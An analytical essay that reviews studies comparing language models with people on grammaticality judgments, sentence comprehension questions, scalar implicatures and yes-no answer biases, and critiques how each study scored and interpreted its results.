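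Leivada and colleagues are more convincing when they say that total surprisal is not a judgment of grammaticality. People can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, which its total surprisal alone cannot show. Under some linguistic theories, an ideal grammar would give ungrammatical sentences a probability of zero, which would provide a clear cut-off. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* points out that a useful language model should not do this, because it has to handle the mistakes in real text.

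### Whether grammar or frequency explains the pairs

The three researchers also offer another explanation for the near-perfect results on pairs. The model may assign higher probability to correct sentences only because its training data contain more text like them, and not because it has learned any rule.

This explanation is more plausible for some constructions than for others. For "still perhaps drives", a model could prefer the other order because "perhaps still" is more common, and counts of short word sequences might be enough. Frequency helps less when many words separate the parts that have to match, as in centre embedding, where the models did badly. Eighty sentences can't rule out the explanation for the other seven areas. A better test would use pairs in which the incorrect sentence contains the more common word sequences.

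In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if probabilities mark the limits of grammar, ungrammatical sentences should produce a spike in surprisal that sets them apart from other linguistic violations. They concluded that probabilities are not a reliable stand-in for grammaticality and that differences in probability alone are not enough to determine what a model knows about syntax.

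Their conclusion is right for comparisons between different kinds of oddness, because a sentence's meaning also affects its probability. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but its surprisal may be higher than that of a sentence with a small agreement error. A model could therefore show no surprisal spike specific to grammatical errors and still assign Chomsky's sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless".

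### Equal standards for people and models

Each side accuses the other of treating people and models unequally. Leivada and colleagues object that Hu and colleagues call the models' abilities human-like without asking any people to choose between the paired sentences. They also point out that Hu and Levy had themselves warned against treating prompted judgments and probabilities as the same thing.

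The first complaint is fair, because a claim about human-like performance on pairs needs human results on pairs. The second is weaker, because Hu and Levy warned against replacing one measure with the other, and correlating two measures does not require them to be the same. Psychologists, for example, routinely relate reading times to written answers.

The original test was unequal in the other direction. People were told which keys to press, and the models were not. Dentella and colleagues also excluded 14 of the 94 people who took part for failing at least one attention check, which were very easy sentences such as "Red is new door the", but applied no such check to the models. It is reasonable to remove inattentive people from a study of grammar, but their failures show that people, too, need more than knowledge of grammar to do the task.

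*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues against applying human standards to models without good reason, and against dismissing a real competence because it differs from the human one. On this view, giving people and models identical instructions does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same question can be easy for a person and unfamiliar to a model.

Dentella and colleagues warn that this reasoning could make the claim that language models have human-like abilities impossible to disprove, because the models' supporters could reject any test that the models fail. They add that people cite fluent output as evidence of grammatical knowledge, so poor judgments should count as evidence against such knowledge.

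This objection is strong when researchers choose a test after seeing the results. It is weaker here because linguists were already using minimal pairs with language models in 2018. Supporters can also answer it by stating in advance what would count as failure. For example, a model that gave the incorrect sentence the higher probability in half of the pairs would have failed the test used by Hu and colleagues.

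The importance of the yes-no result also depends on the claim being tested. Researchers who want a model to stand in for a human participant in linguistics need it to judge single sentences, and davinci2 and davinci3 were unsuitable for that. But if the claim is that a model has picked up regularities of English grammar from text, the yes-no question is a task demand, meaning that answering it takes more than the knowledge being tested.

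Each side has at times claimed more than its test could support. In their later replies, the three researchers say they had made only a narrow claim about judgments of certain constructions, but the original paper ends its discussion of the yes bias by saying that the models had learned neither the relevant rules nor the meanings of words. Hu and colleagues draw a general conclusion about language models from 80 sentences and their counterparts.

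### Replies that are hard to score

A smaller dispute concerns replies that did not follow the instructions. Leivada and colleagues found that Hu and colleagues had counted one model's answer, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a correct C. Leivada's group doubts that anyone would accept such an answer from a person.

The reply counts as a failure if the score measures how well the model follows instructions, but it is ambiguous as evidence about grammar, since the final letter may be the model's answer or a stray initial. Reporting such replies separately is safest.

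How the odd replies are scored makes little difference to the main results. Hu and colleagues could not code 4% of the replies from davinci2 and davinci3 as either letter. When the three researchers counted all the odd replies as wrong, people were more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3, which were already near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still did better than the older models.

The three researchers suggest that the newer models may have done well because the sentences were already online and people were discussing them on social media. This is possible, but some of the sentences came from earlier linguistic studies, so the older models may have seen them too. Testing the models on new sentences with the same structures would show whether memory helped.

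### Sentences on which people disagree

The original scoring labels each sentence correct or incorrect and counts a person who disagrees with the label as wrong. Dentella and colleagues attribute most human errors to tiredness, distraction and pressing the wrong key, but they also mention some real variation in judgments. One of the sentences they label correct contains "the child who the lawnmower had startled", where some people would insist on "whom".

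Hu and colleagues report further disagreement, with 43% of participants judging sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" to be grammatical. Only ten people judged the adverb sentences, so the figure is probably a share of answers rather than of participants. For the pronoun sentences, one group of participants gave answers that matched the labels, and another judged every sentence grammatical. The sentences labeled ungrammatical used "themselves" for one person, which is normal English for some speakers.

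Mistakes caused by inattention should be scattered across sentences and people. When one group of speakers consistently accepts singular "themselves", a difference in their English is a better explanation than inattention.

Labels of this kind also distort the comparison with models. If people accept the sentence about Gary 43% of the time, they score 57% on it. A model that always rejects it scores 100% and appears to beat people by 43 percentage points, although it only gives the majority's answer. If the model always accepts the sentence, it scores zero, even though many native speakers would agree with it. GPT-4 therefore outperformed people only in the sense that it agreed with the labels more often than they did. Leivada's group also argues that outperforming people does not make a model humanlike.

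Disagreement among people can also look like instability in a model. Suppose a model has learned from many writers, and its probability of accepting a sentence matches the 43% of human answers that accept it. If it answers at random with that probability, its answers will match the group's acceptance rate but vary from one trial to the next, whereas each person tends to answer consistently.

Researchers could instead compare a model's acceptance rate for each sentence with the human rate, or check whether its answers fit those of any particular group of speakers. They would also have to decide whose judgments to ask for, because Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu find that GPT-4o can match either ordinary speakers or experts, depending on how the prompt presents the task.

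### Ratings and choices from the same model

*Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) tested ChatGPT at almost the same time, on a much larger scale and with other forms of judgment. The study used the version dated 13 February and 2,355 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. The sentences illustrate 148 contrasts between a construction that linguists accept and one that they reject or consider doubtful. The human judgments came from a 2013 survey of 936 people by Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida.

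Qiu and colleagues gave ChatGPT three tasks. In one, it rated each sentence against "Who said my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?", which had a fixed score of 100. In another, it rated each sentence from 1 to 7. In the third, it chose the more acceptable of two sentences. They ran every item 50 times, with only one test item in each session.

| Task | Correlation with people's judgments | Contrasts on which ChatGPT's average agreed with linguists |
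|---|---|---|
| Rating against a reference sentence | 0.69 | 139 of 148 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.72 | 141 of 148 |
| Choice between two sentences | 0.39 | 133 of 148 |

The rating tasks test the claim that models need to see a pair. ChatGPT rated each test sentence without its partner, and its ratings still correlated with people's across more than 2,000 sentences. On the seven-point scale, it rated the better sentences above the worse ones by almost the same average margin as people did.

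A rating does not require a fixed boundary between yes and no. Qiu and colleagues also converted ratings to a common scale, which cancels any tendency to give high or low scores throughout. A model with a strong yes bias can therefore do well on this measure. The method has two other advantages over the original yes-no test. Each score is an average over 50 sessions, and the prompts for at least two of the tasks asked ChatGPT to act as a linguist.

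In the choice task, ChatGPT was right 88% of the time and people 89%. In the yes-no test by Dentella and colleagues, ChatGPT was right 57% of the time. Part of this gap must come from the material, because the 80 sentences in that test include constructions that people also find hard. The two studies can't show how much of the rest of the gap comes from the form of the question, because no one gave this version of ChatGPT both tests with the same sentences.

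ChatGPT and people also made different errors in the choice task, despite their similar totals. ChatGPT was more accurate than people on 457 pairs and less accurate on 168. On some pairs, more than 90% of people chose the sentence that linguists prefer, while ChatGPT chose the other one in more than 90% of its sessions. For example, people preferred "Who the hell asked who out?" to "Who asked who the hell out?", and ChatGPT preferred the second. Its answers to such pairs were very stable, so stable answers are not necessarily human-like.

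Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the choice task, which removes the differences between constructions and leaves only the finer contrast within each pair. Ratings correlate well if people and ChatGPT agree that one construction sounds better than another, even when they disagree about the two sentences within a pair. Sentence order may also have lowered the correlation, because each pair appeared in only one order. A preference for the first or second position would make ChatGPT consistently wrong on particular pairs. It would not affect the average much, because the better sentence came first in half of the pairs for each contrast.

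In this study's choice task, ordinary speakers reliably preferred the linguists' choice for 135 to 139 of the 148 contrasts, depending on the statistical test. ChatGPT did so for 130 or 131. Since even ordinary speakers didn't reliably share the linguists' preference on every contrast, a score against linguists' labels is an imperfect measure of how closely a model's judgments match those of ordinary speakers.

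### Rejected sentences in later models

Later models do not simply show the same yes bias as earlier ones. Hwang (2026, *Acta Psychologica*) compared 10 recent models with 94 people on five constructions that leave out words, including gapping ("Ana ordered tea and Ben coffee", which omits the second verb) and sluicing ("Someone called, but I don't know who"). The models and people judged sentences and said what the sentences could mean, giving 4,000 responses from the models and 3,760 from the people.

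Overall, the models appeared to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but they often rejected grammatical sentences with infrequent constructions such as gapping and sluicing, which is the opposite of the error a yes bias would produce. Larger models seemed to do better on the grammaticality judgments, but neither size nor reasoning ability improved their interpretations. People were clearly sensitive to the distinctions in both tasks. Hwang concludes that current models lack language competence and do not convincingly explain human language.

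The improvement with size fits earlier evidence that larger models handle questions about grammar better, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they know more about rare constructions. Gemma 4's high yes-no scores in White and Arase's tests do not show which explanation is right, because those tests used different constructions. Comparing the probabilities of Hwang's gapping and sluicing sentences with those of closely matched ungrammatical versions would help to separate the two explanations. If a model gives the grammatical version the higher probability but still rejects it when asked, the difficulty lies at least partly in the judgment task.

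## The dispute over comprehension questions

One objection to the yes-no grammaticality test was that judging sentences is a separate skill from understanding them. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, responded by asking models about the content of short texts. For example, they gave the text "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. They argue that training prepares the models for exactly this task, so its form should not hinder them. The final version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in November 2024.

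### Forty questions about who did what to whom

The 40 items use common verbs such as "hug" and "cook" and contain no negation or pronouns. Half of them name three people and half name five. In each half, the target answer is yes for ten questions and no for the other ten.

Dentella and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Bard, Falcon, Mixtral and Gemini between December 2023 and February 2024. Each model answered every question three times at any length, and then three times with an instruction to use just one word. The 400 people were native speakers of English who could see the text as they answered. Half of them received the one-word instruction. Each person answered 20 of the questions three times, which makes 24,000 replies from people, compared with 1,680 from the models. (The abstract gives a total of 26,680, but these figures add up to 25,680.)

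As a group, the models were not reliably better than chance, but they differed widely. Averaged over both formats, GPT-4 gave the target answer 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and Bard less often than expected by chance. People gave it about 90% of the time. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language. They added that even the best model did worse than the best people, since 51 of the 400 made no errors. That comparison favours people, because the best of 400 will usually be further above the group's average than the best of seven. The other 349 people made at least one error, even though the questions were supposed to be very simple.

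The one-word instruction multiplied the models' odds of giving the target answer by about 2.8 and made no significant difference for people. Part of this contrast may come from the procedure. The people allowed to answer at any length all replied with one word anyway, so both groups of people effectively took the same test. For the models, the scoring rule changed with the format. They often wrote long replies even after the one-word instruction, and Dentella and colleagues then scored only the first relevant piece of information, so a correct "Yes" earned the point even if the explanation contradicted it. In the open format, a clear error later in the reply could lose the model the point.

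### The same questions with the text hidden

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, argued that the study had overestimated people and underestimated models. The journal version, by Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), has the stronger title *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*. It adds a test of GPT-5 and replaces one analysis.

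Both versions report the same survey, in which 120 people gave one-word answers to the original questions. Half saw the text and the question on one page, while the other half read the text first and then saw the question without it.

| Respondent | Test | Target answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, original study | Text visible | 90% |
| People, new survey | Text visible | 85.2% |
| People, new survey | Text hidden | 73.0% |
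| Falcon | One-word answer | 76% |
| GPT-4 | One-word answer | 81% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | Direct answer to the question | 100% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Probability of "Yes" against "No" | 100% |

The scores for Falcon and GPT-4 come from the original data. Given these scores and the models' averages over both formats, Falcon must have scored about 56% and GPT-4 about 85% when they could answer at any length. GPT-4 was therefore an exception to the rule that models scored higher with one-word answers.

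The preprint presented the condition with visible text as a replication of the original result, but the journal version reports that people did significantly worse than in the original study. Rakshit and colleagues say this is because the original scores included two very easy attention checks, which made up 5% of the trials. Dentella and colleagues write that they left the checks out. Even including them would explain very little of the difference, because adding 5% of perfect answers raises a score of 85.2% only to 85.9%. More likely, people did better in the original study because they saw every question three times and could improve with practice, while the new survey asked each question once.

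Practice and instructions can distort any comparison of this kind. Andrew Lampinen discussed the problem in a 2024 case study of nested sentences, where people received instructions and examples that models did not. The difference in treatment is less clear in the comprehension study, because Rakshit and colleagues infer from the original replies that the models, like the people, did not start afresh with each question. They suggest that a model may then treat a repeated question as a hint that its first answer was wrong, much as children did in the experiments with juice. They therefore do not compare how stable people's and models' answers are.

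### Whether hiding the text makes a fair match

People who could see the text outscored GPT-4 by 4 percentage points and Falcon by 9. Those who could not see it scored below both models, though only 3 points below Falcon, which is little more than one question in 40.

Rakshit and colleagues defend hiding the text by arguing that people normally hear or read a sentence once. They cite eye-movement research in which readers go back mainly when they have not understood something. If the text stays visible, a participant can read the question and then search for the relevant name, which they regard as problem-solving rather than comprehension.

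They acknowledge that a model has the whole text available while it answers. This seriously weakens the comparison, because hiding the text adds a task demand for people only. Someone can understand that Mary kissed Cleo and, a few seconds later, may not remember which of the three women did the kissing. The version with visible text is a fairer test of whether models understand such sentences as well as people do, and in that version people did better than every model in the original study.

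The match is still not exact. A standard left-to-right model processes the text before it reaches the question, and when it answers, it can use only what it computed on that first pass. A person who looks back can reread the sentence knowing what to look for. In this respect the older models were somewhere between the two groups of people. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, can copy the relevant sentence into those steps, which is close to rereading it. Rakshit and colleagues therefore compare o1-mini and GPT-5 with the people who could see the text, and both models did better than they did.

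The 73% is more useful as a measurement of people, because it shows that these texts are hard to take in at one reading, although Dentella and colleagues describe their linguistic complexity as minimal. Several similar names, unusual punctuation and irrelevant statements add to the difficulty.

### Was Mary kissed?

Some of the answers marked wrong may not be errors. In one item, Cleo kissed Alice and Mary kissed Alice. The item continues, "Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary. In this context, was Mary kissed?" Mary kissed both Cleo and Alice, but the text doesn't mention anyone kissing her, so the target answer is no.

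However, the text does not say that nobody kissed Mary, so both answers depend on a pragmatic inference. A reader who answers no has to assume that the text mentions every kiss that matters, while one who answers yes has to assume that Cleo or Alice kissed her back, as people often do. Rakshit and colleagues say that the target answers require people to ignore every inference from context, but a reader who did that would say that the text leaves the question open. The scoring therefore counts one reasonable inference as correct and another as wrong. Asking "Does the text say that anyone kissed Mary?" would remove the ambiguity, because the answer is plainly no.

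Dentella and colleagues saw the problem. In their example, Steve hugged Molly and Molly kissed Donna, and they accept that some people might say Molly was kissed too. They list such readings among the reasons people did not score 100%, but they take the models' errors as evidence that the models do not understand.

The Mixtral reply that Goldberg and colleagues use to illustrate the point is a weak example. Mixtral answered yes to the question about Mary, explaining that she might have "witnessed or joined" the first kiss and that everything pointed to her taking part in kissing. Goldberg and colleagues count this as a sound justification. But the reply doesn't mention Cleo or Alice kissing her back, and a model that confused kissing with being kissed could have given the same reply.

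The pattern across verbs is better evidence. In 40% of the items, the question is about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. People gave fewer target answers to these questions in the original study and in both conditions of the new survey. The reported effects are in log odds. In the new survey, they would correspond to roughly the following accuracies if all people and all items of a given type were alike:

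| New survey | Kissing, hugging, greeting | Other verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Text visible | 73% | 93% |
| Text hidden | 61% | 81% |

On these estimates, being able to reread helped by about 12 percentage points for both kinds of verb and left a difference of about 20 points between them. If people were simply forgetting who kissed whom, rereading should have reduced that difference. The result fits the view that many people understood the text and gave a different but sensible answer.

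Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models, had even more trouble with these verbs. Their odds of giving the target answer were seven to nine times lower than with other verbs. Rakshit and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models are sensitive to the same inference. That is possible, but a general bias toward answering "yes" would produce the same pattern if questions about kissing and hugging have "no" as their target more often than the rest. The reported analyses compare types of verb without separating the items by target answer. Assuming that kisses are mutual can only cause an error when the target is "no", because if Alice kissed Mary, then Mary was kissed whether or not she kissed Alice back. Separate results for the two targets would distinguish a "yes" bias from the inference.

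### What the Llama result rules out

Rakshit and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 by adding "Yes" or "No" to the end of each item and comparing the log probabilities of the two resulting texts. The text with the target answer was more probable for all 40 items.

A simple preference for "No" cannot explain the model's perfect score. The three sample items that Rakshit and colleagues print all have "No" as their target, but the full set has 20 "Yes" targets and 20 "No" targets, so a model that always answered "No" would be right on only half of the items. The scoring does not cancel a preference for one answer, so the information from the text must have outweighed any such preference on every item.

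The model was less certain when the question involved kissing, hugging or greeting. The probabilities are more informative than the answers here, since a model that answers every item correctly leaves no errors to analyse.

The same model's much lower score when it wrote its answers is harder to explain. In the one-word format, a model that gives the right word the higher probability and writes the more probable word should also score 100%, yet Llama 2 scored below the people who could see the text. Even a small preference decides which of two words is more probable, so the usual argument for measuring probabilities, that they reveal preferences too small to affect an answer, does not apply here.

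Several explanations are possible. The original test may have picked words partly at random, or earlier questions in the session may have influenced the replies. The model may also have favoured the correct one of the two words but begun its reply with an explanation that led to the wrong conclusion. Recording the probabilities of all first words under the original prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the result is good evidence that Llama 2 had the relevant information, though only weak evidence about why it failed to use it. Rakshit and colleagues report probabilities only for Llama 2, so the result does not show that the other models had the information too.

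### Who decides whether a long answer is right

The two versions of the reanalysis differ most in how they check the scores for open answers. In the preprint, two coders reviewed the models' replies and judged that Dentella and colleagues had scored 25% of them wrongly or too harshly. In one of the clear cases, the text says that Molly laughed at Andrew, and Falcon answered that yes, Molly had laughed at him. This is the target answer, but the original coding marks it as incorrect.

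Other cases depend on what counts as understanding. Llama 2 correctly answered that Mary had not been kissed, but it explained that she had received the kisses rather than given them, which is backwards. The response was marked down, which Goldberg and colleagues cite as a coding error. Marking it down is defensible in a test of comprehension, because the explanation is evidence that the model had not understood who kissed whom.

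For the journal version, Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to judge all 840 open replies as accurate or inaccurate, with at least five judges per reply. The researchers changed a reply's original score only if at least 80% of its judges disagreed with it. By this rule, 191 replies (22.7%) had been wrongly scored as inaccurate and 54 (6.4%) as accurate. Correcting these errors would raise the models' accuracy in the open format by about 16 percentage points.

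This is fairer than relying on two members of the research team, but agreement among four of five judges is a low threshold. If the judges guessed at random, at least four would call a given reply accurate 19% of the time. They would do so more often if they tended to accept fluent explanations. If each judge had a 60% chance of calling any reply accurate, regardless of its content, 34% of replies would meet the threshold for "accurate" and only 9% would meet the threshold for "inaccurate". The imbalance between the two kinds of correction could therefore come partly from a yes bias among the judges.

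Enough judges agreed with the original score to meet the threshold for 32.7% of the replies, and enough disagreed with it for 29.2%. The judges were split on the rest. The survey therefore casts doubt on the original scores for open answers but doesn't provide clearly better ones. Comparing only the final yes or no with the target would at least be repeatable, though it would ignore wrong explanations. The dispute doesn't affect the one-word scores for GPT-4 and Falcon.

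A similar problem affects seven sentences that Dentella and colleagues discuss at the start of their paper as examples of models' poor grammatical judgment. Rakshit and colleagues report that when the 120 participants in the new survey rated these sentences from 1 to 7, the average ratings conflicted with the labels for six of them. For instance, "More people have been to Russia than I have" is labeled ungrammatical but received an average rating of 4.85. The count of six treats any rating above 3.5 as grammatical. The midpoint of the scale is 4, and using that boundary would reduce the conflicts to five, because one sentence, rated 3.76 in the preprint, would then agree with its label. With either boundary, most of these labels do not match how ordinary speakers judge the sentences.

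### Giving people and models the same extra work

Hiding the text made the task harder only for people. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave people and models the same extra work. They placed arithmetic between the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and asked for both the sums and an answer to a question about the sentence. In a second condition, respondents could ignore the arithmetic, and in a third there was none.

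Half of the sentences describe something implausible, such as a cocktail that blended a bartender. An inattentive reader may assume that the bartender blended the cocktail, because that makes sense. Emura and Sugawara therefore measured how much worse respondents did on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. The table shows the results for people.

| Sentence | No arithmetic | Arithmetic to ignore | Arithmetic to solve |
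|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

The difference, calculated before rounding, grows from 2.5 percentage points without arithmetic to 6.4 with it. This is only suggestive, because 19 of the 33 participants did not meet the inclusion criteria, and Emura and Sugawara considered the remaining 14 too few for a statistical test.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini generally showed the same pattern, although the last two still answered almost everything correctly. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 did about as badly when they could ignore the arithmetic as when they had to solve it, so their difficulty apparently came from the broken-up text rather than from doing two things at once.

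Comparing questions whose correct answer is yes with those whose correct answer is no helps to separate a plausible reading of the sentence from a bias toward answering no. A respondent who takes the sentence about the cocktail to mean that the bartender did the blending will wrongly say no to "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?" and wrongly say yes to "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?". A respondent who just tends to say no to strange questions will make only the first error. Solving sums increased the effect of plausibility in all seven models when the correct answer was yes, but only in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini when it was no. The evidence that a model replaced the stated meaning with a more sensible one is therefore much stronger for these three than for the other four.

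The same arithmetic may not burden people and models equally. People added only pairs of one-digit numbers because anything longer was too hard for them, while the models also added numbers of up to 30 digits. A model that fails on such material is not necessarily running short of memory as a person does. But the experiment shows that an unrelated task can change how some models interpret a sentence they understand well on its own.

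### How thinking changes "some" and "or"

Extra reasoning can also change how a model interprets a sentence. If a speaker says "Some boys play", most listeners conclude that not all of them do. Logically, the sentence would still be true if they all played. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), Kou, Yang and colleagues asked reasoning models whether the speaker believes that not all boys play, varying only how much each model reasoned before answering.

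With thinking switched off, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" for 38.8% of 300 test items. With thinking on and no set length, it did so for 1.1%. The everyday reading of "or", which people usually take to mean "not both", also fell by about 38 percentage points. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest reduced the everyday reading by 21 points for "some" and 19 for "or".

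In this question, the everyday reading corresponds to "yes", so a weaker yes bias after thinking would look like a more literal reading. Kou and colleagues therefore also used a version with the question's polarity flipped, in which a weaker yes bias would look like a less literal reading. They counted a model as becoming more literal only if the change for "some" or "or" was significant and held up under checks of this kind. Of 40 open models, 30 met this standard. Four became less literal, five showed no significant change, and one became more literal only in the yes-no format.

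They also replaced yes and no with a choice between three options, and 21 of the 24 models tested this way again became more literal. The question in this version is what follows from the sentence, not what the speaker believes, which may itself encourage a literal reading. The size of the effect depended heavily on the format. For gpt-oss-20b, the everyday reading of "some" fell by 31 points in the yes-no version and by 1 point in the three-way version. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose by 21 points in the yes-no version and fell by 5 in the three-way version. The shift toward literal readings is therefore well supported across many open models, but the result for any one model in a single format is not well supported.

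Kou and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and made it answer, to find out when its reading changes. The model gave the everyday reading of "some" for 36% of items before any reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end. Reasoning seems at first to move its answers towards what the speaker probably meant, and later towards strict logic. Cutting the reasoning short may itself affect the answer, so the forced answers aren't direct evidence of an interpretation inside the model.

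Most of these models became more literal when they thought more, but people may do the opposite. Kou and colleagues cite experiments in which adults under time pressure or memory load were less likely to reject "Some elephants are mammals", which is literally true. Other researchers dispute this result.

A more literal reading might help reasoning models with the questions about kissing, where the everyday assumption leads to the wrong target. That could partly explain why o1-mini and GPT-5 scored 100%, but the effect does not extend to every kind of inference. Thinking made Qwen3-8B better at tasks that depend on context, such as understanding indirect answers, where its accuracy on one collection rose by 17.5 points. The assumption that a kiss is mutual depends on knowledge of how people behave, so it may have more in common with those tasks than with the interpretation of "some".

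Whether reasoning appears to help or harm comprehension depends on which reading the researchers mark as correct. On one set of items that counted the everyday reading of "some" or "or" as correct, Qwen3-8B scored 1.2% after full reasoning. When Kou and colleagues took its answer after the first 128 tokens of the same reasoning, it scored 20.5%. The low final score was therefore partly due to the model reaching the everyday reading early and then switching to another.

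## Experiments that vary the wording and the form of the answer

Kou and colleagues reversed some of their questions to check that a model had become more literal and not just less inclined to say yes. The same check works for any yes-no question. For example, someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem could be asked "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Both questions concern the same decision, so a person who answers no to the first should answer yes to the second. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses this pair to illustrate a study in which models tended to answer no to both.

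*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. On everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the difference between yes and no averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing, but that can't explain why a model would answer no both to leaving the meeting and to staying in it, since someone who always prefers inaction would refuse to leave and agree to stay.

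The bias seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 was strongly biased toward answering no, while the base model and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments were not. The older models in the grammaticality dispute leaned toward yes, so the direction of the bias varies between language models.

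### Separating the judgment from the word

Asking in both directions makes it possible to calculate the judgment and the bias separately. Let p₁ be the share of answers in favour of helping when "yes" means help, and p₂ the share in favour of helping when "no" means help. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses

judgment = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂,

both on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose a model says yes to leaving the meeting 30% of the time, and says no to staying 90% of the time. Then p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.9, so the judgment is +0.2, slightly in favour of helping, and the bias is −0.6, strongly toward "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model usually refuses to help, and one who asked only the second would conclude that it nearly always helps.

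The calculation assumes that the two questions are exact opposites, as leaving and staying are. But a person with no strong view can truthfully say no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Huang's questions use approve and oppose, so some of the bias he measured toward "no" could reflect indifference.

Reversal also leaves open what attracts the model. In an instruction to answer "yes or no", the word "yes" also comes first, and it also affirms whatever the question asks about. Huang therefore varied the order of the two words as well. He tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 18 moral dilemmas, with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 when "yes" came first. With "no" first, his figures imply a bias of −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, is the pull toward the word "no", and half the difference,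 −0.21, is a pull toward whichever word came second. (Some of this model's replies were unreadable, so the exact values are less certain than the direction.)

Huang separated the effect of the word "yes" from the effect of affirming by replacing yes and no with neutral labels, such as A and B, and varying which label stood for the affirmative answer. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no bias in the ordinary yes-no test (−0.08), but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative answer. Reversing the yes-no question would not have revealed this bias. Perhaps a bias against the word "yes" cancelled a bias toward affirming in the yes-no test, where affirming always means answering "yes".

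The bias also depends on how close the decision is. Huang models the probability of favouring one side as

p = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's judgment on a separate rating scale, m is how far the wording shifts it, and s is how gradually the answer changes from one side to the other. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two wordings give 88% and 12%. If it strongly favours one side (θ = 0.8), both give more than 99%, and the bias is invisible although m hasn't changed.

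A test made up of clear cases can therefore make any model look unbiased. GPT-5.4 mini's good score without reasoning does reflect little bias, because 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. Gemini 3 Flash had only three close calls, and in the fitted model its low score comes from two large biases in opposite directions. Likewise, on factual questions, a preference for one answer will do the most damage where the respondent knows least, which is also where people tend to show acquiescence.

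### Survey questions that invite agreement

Survey researchers would expect models to lean toward agreement if they answer as people do. Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested this in 2024, along with four other biases known from human surveys. For example, they reworded a question about whether the respondent was more a sharer or a receiver of news on social media so that it began "wouldn't you say". Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Tjuatja's team found the models changed their answers in response to such rewording, but without a consistent pattern. Braun points out that the team had only 176 questions for this bias, that "wouldn't you" is ambiguous, and that the models were of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation.

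Braun ran a larger test with five newer models on passages from legal documents. The neutral question about a contract clause offered the answers "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". He concludes that in English the models lean toward answering "no", whether that answer means agreement or disagreement.

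His own counts do not support that conclusion. For the version with "disagree", he compares the number of noes with the number of times the model had chosen "Void", or its equivalent, in the neutral question. But "no, I don't disagree" means that the clause is valid, so the noes should be compared with the number of "Valid" answers. By that comparison, all five models answered no too rarely. The next table combines the two opposite questions for the 3,394 English items. A consistent respondent would answer yes exactly half the time.

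| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree...?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree...?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the models leaned toward yes, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A model that often overlooked the "dis" in "disagree" could produce the figures for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, but not those for the other two. The neutral question always listed "Valid" first, so a preference for the first option would make the later yes-no answers look more negative than they are. Braun still establishes that the wording changed the answers a great deal. He found no clear pattern in German and Polish.

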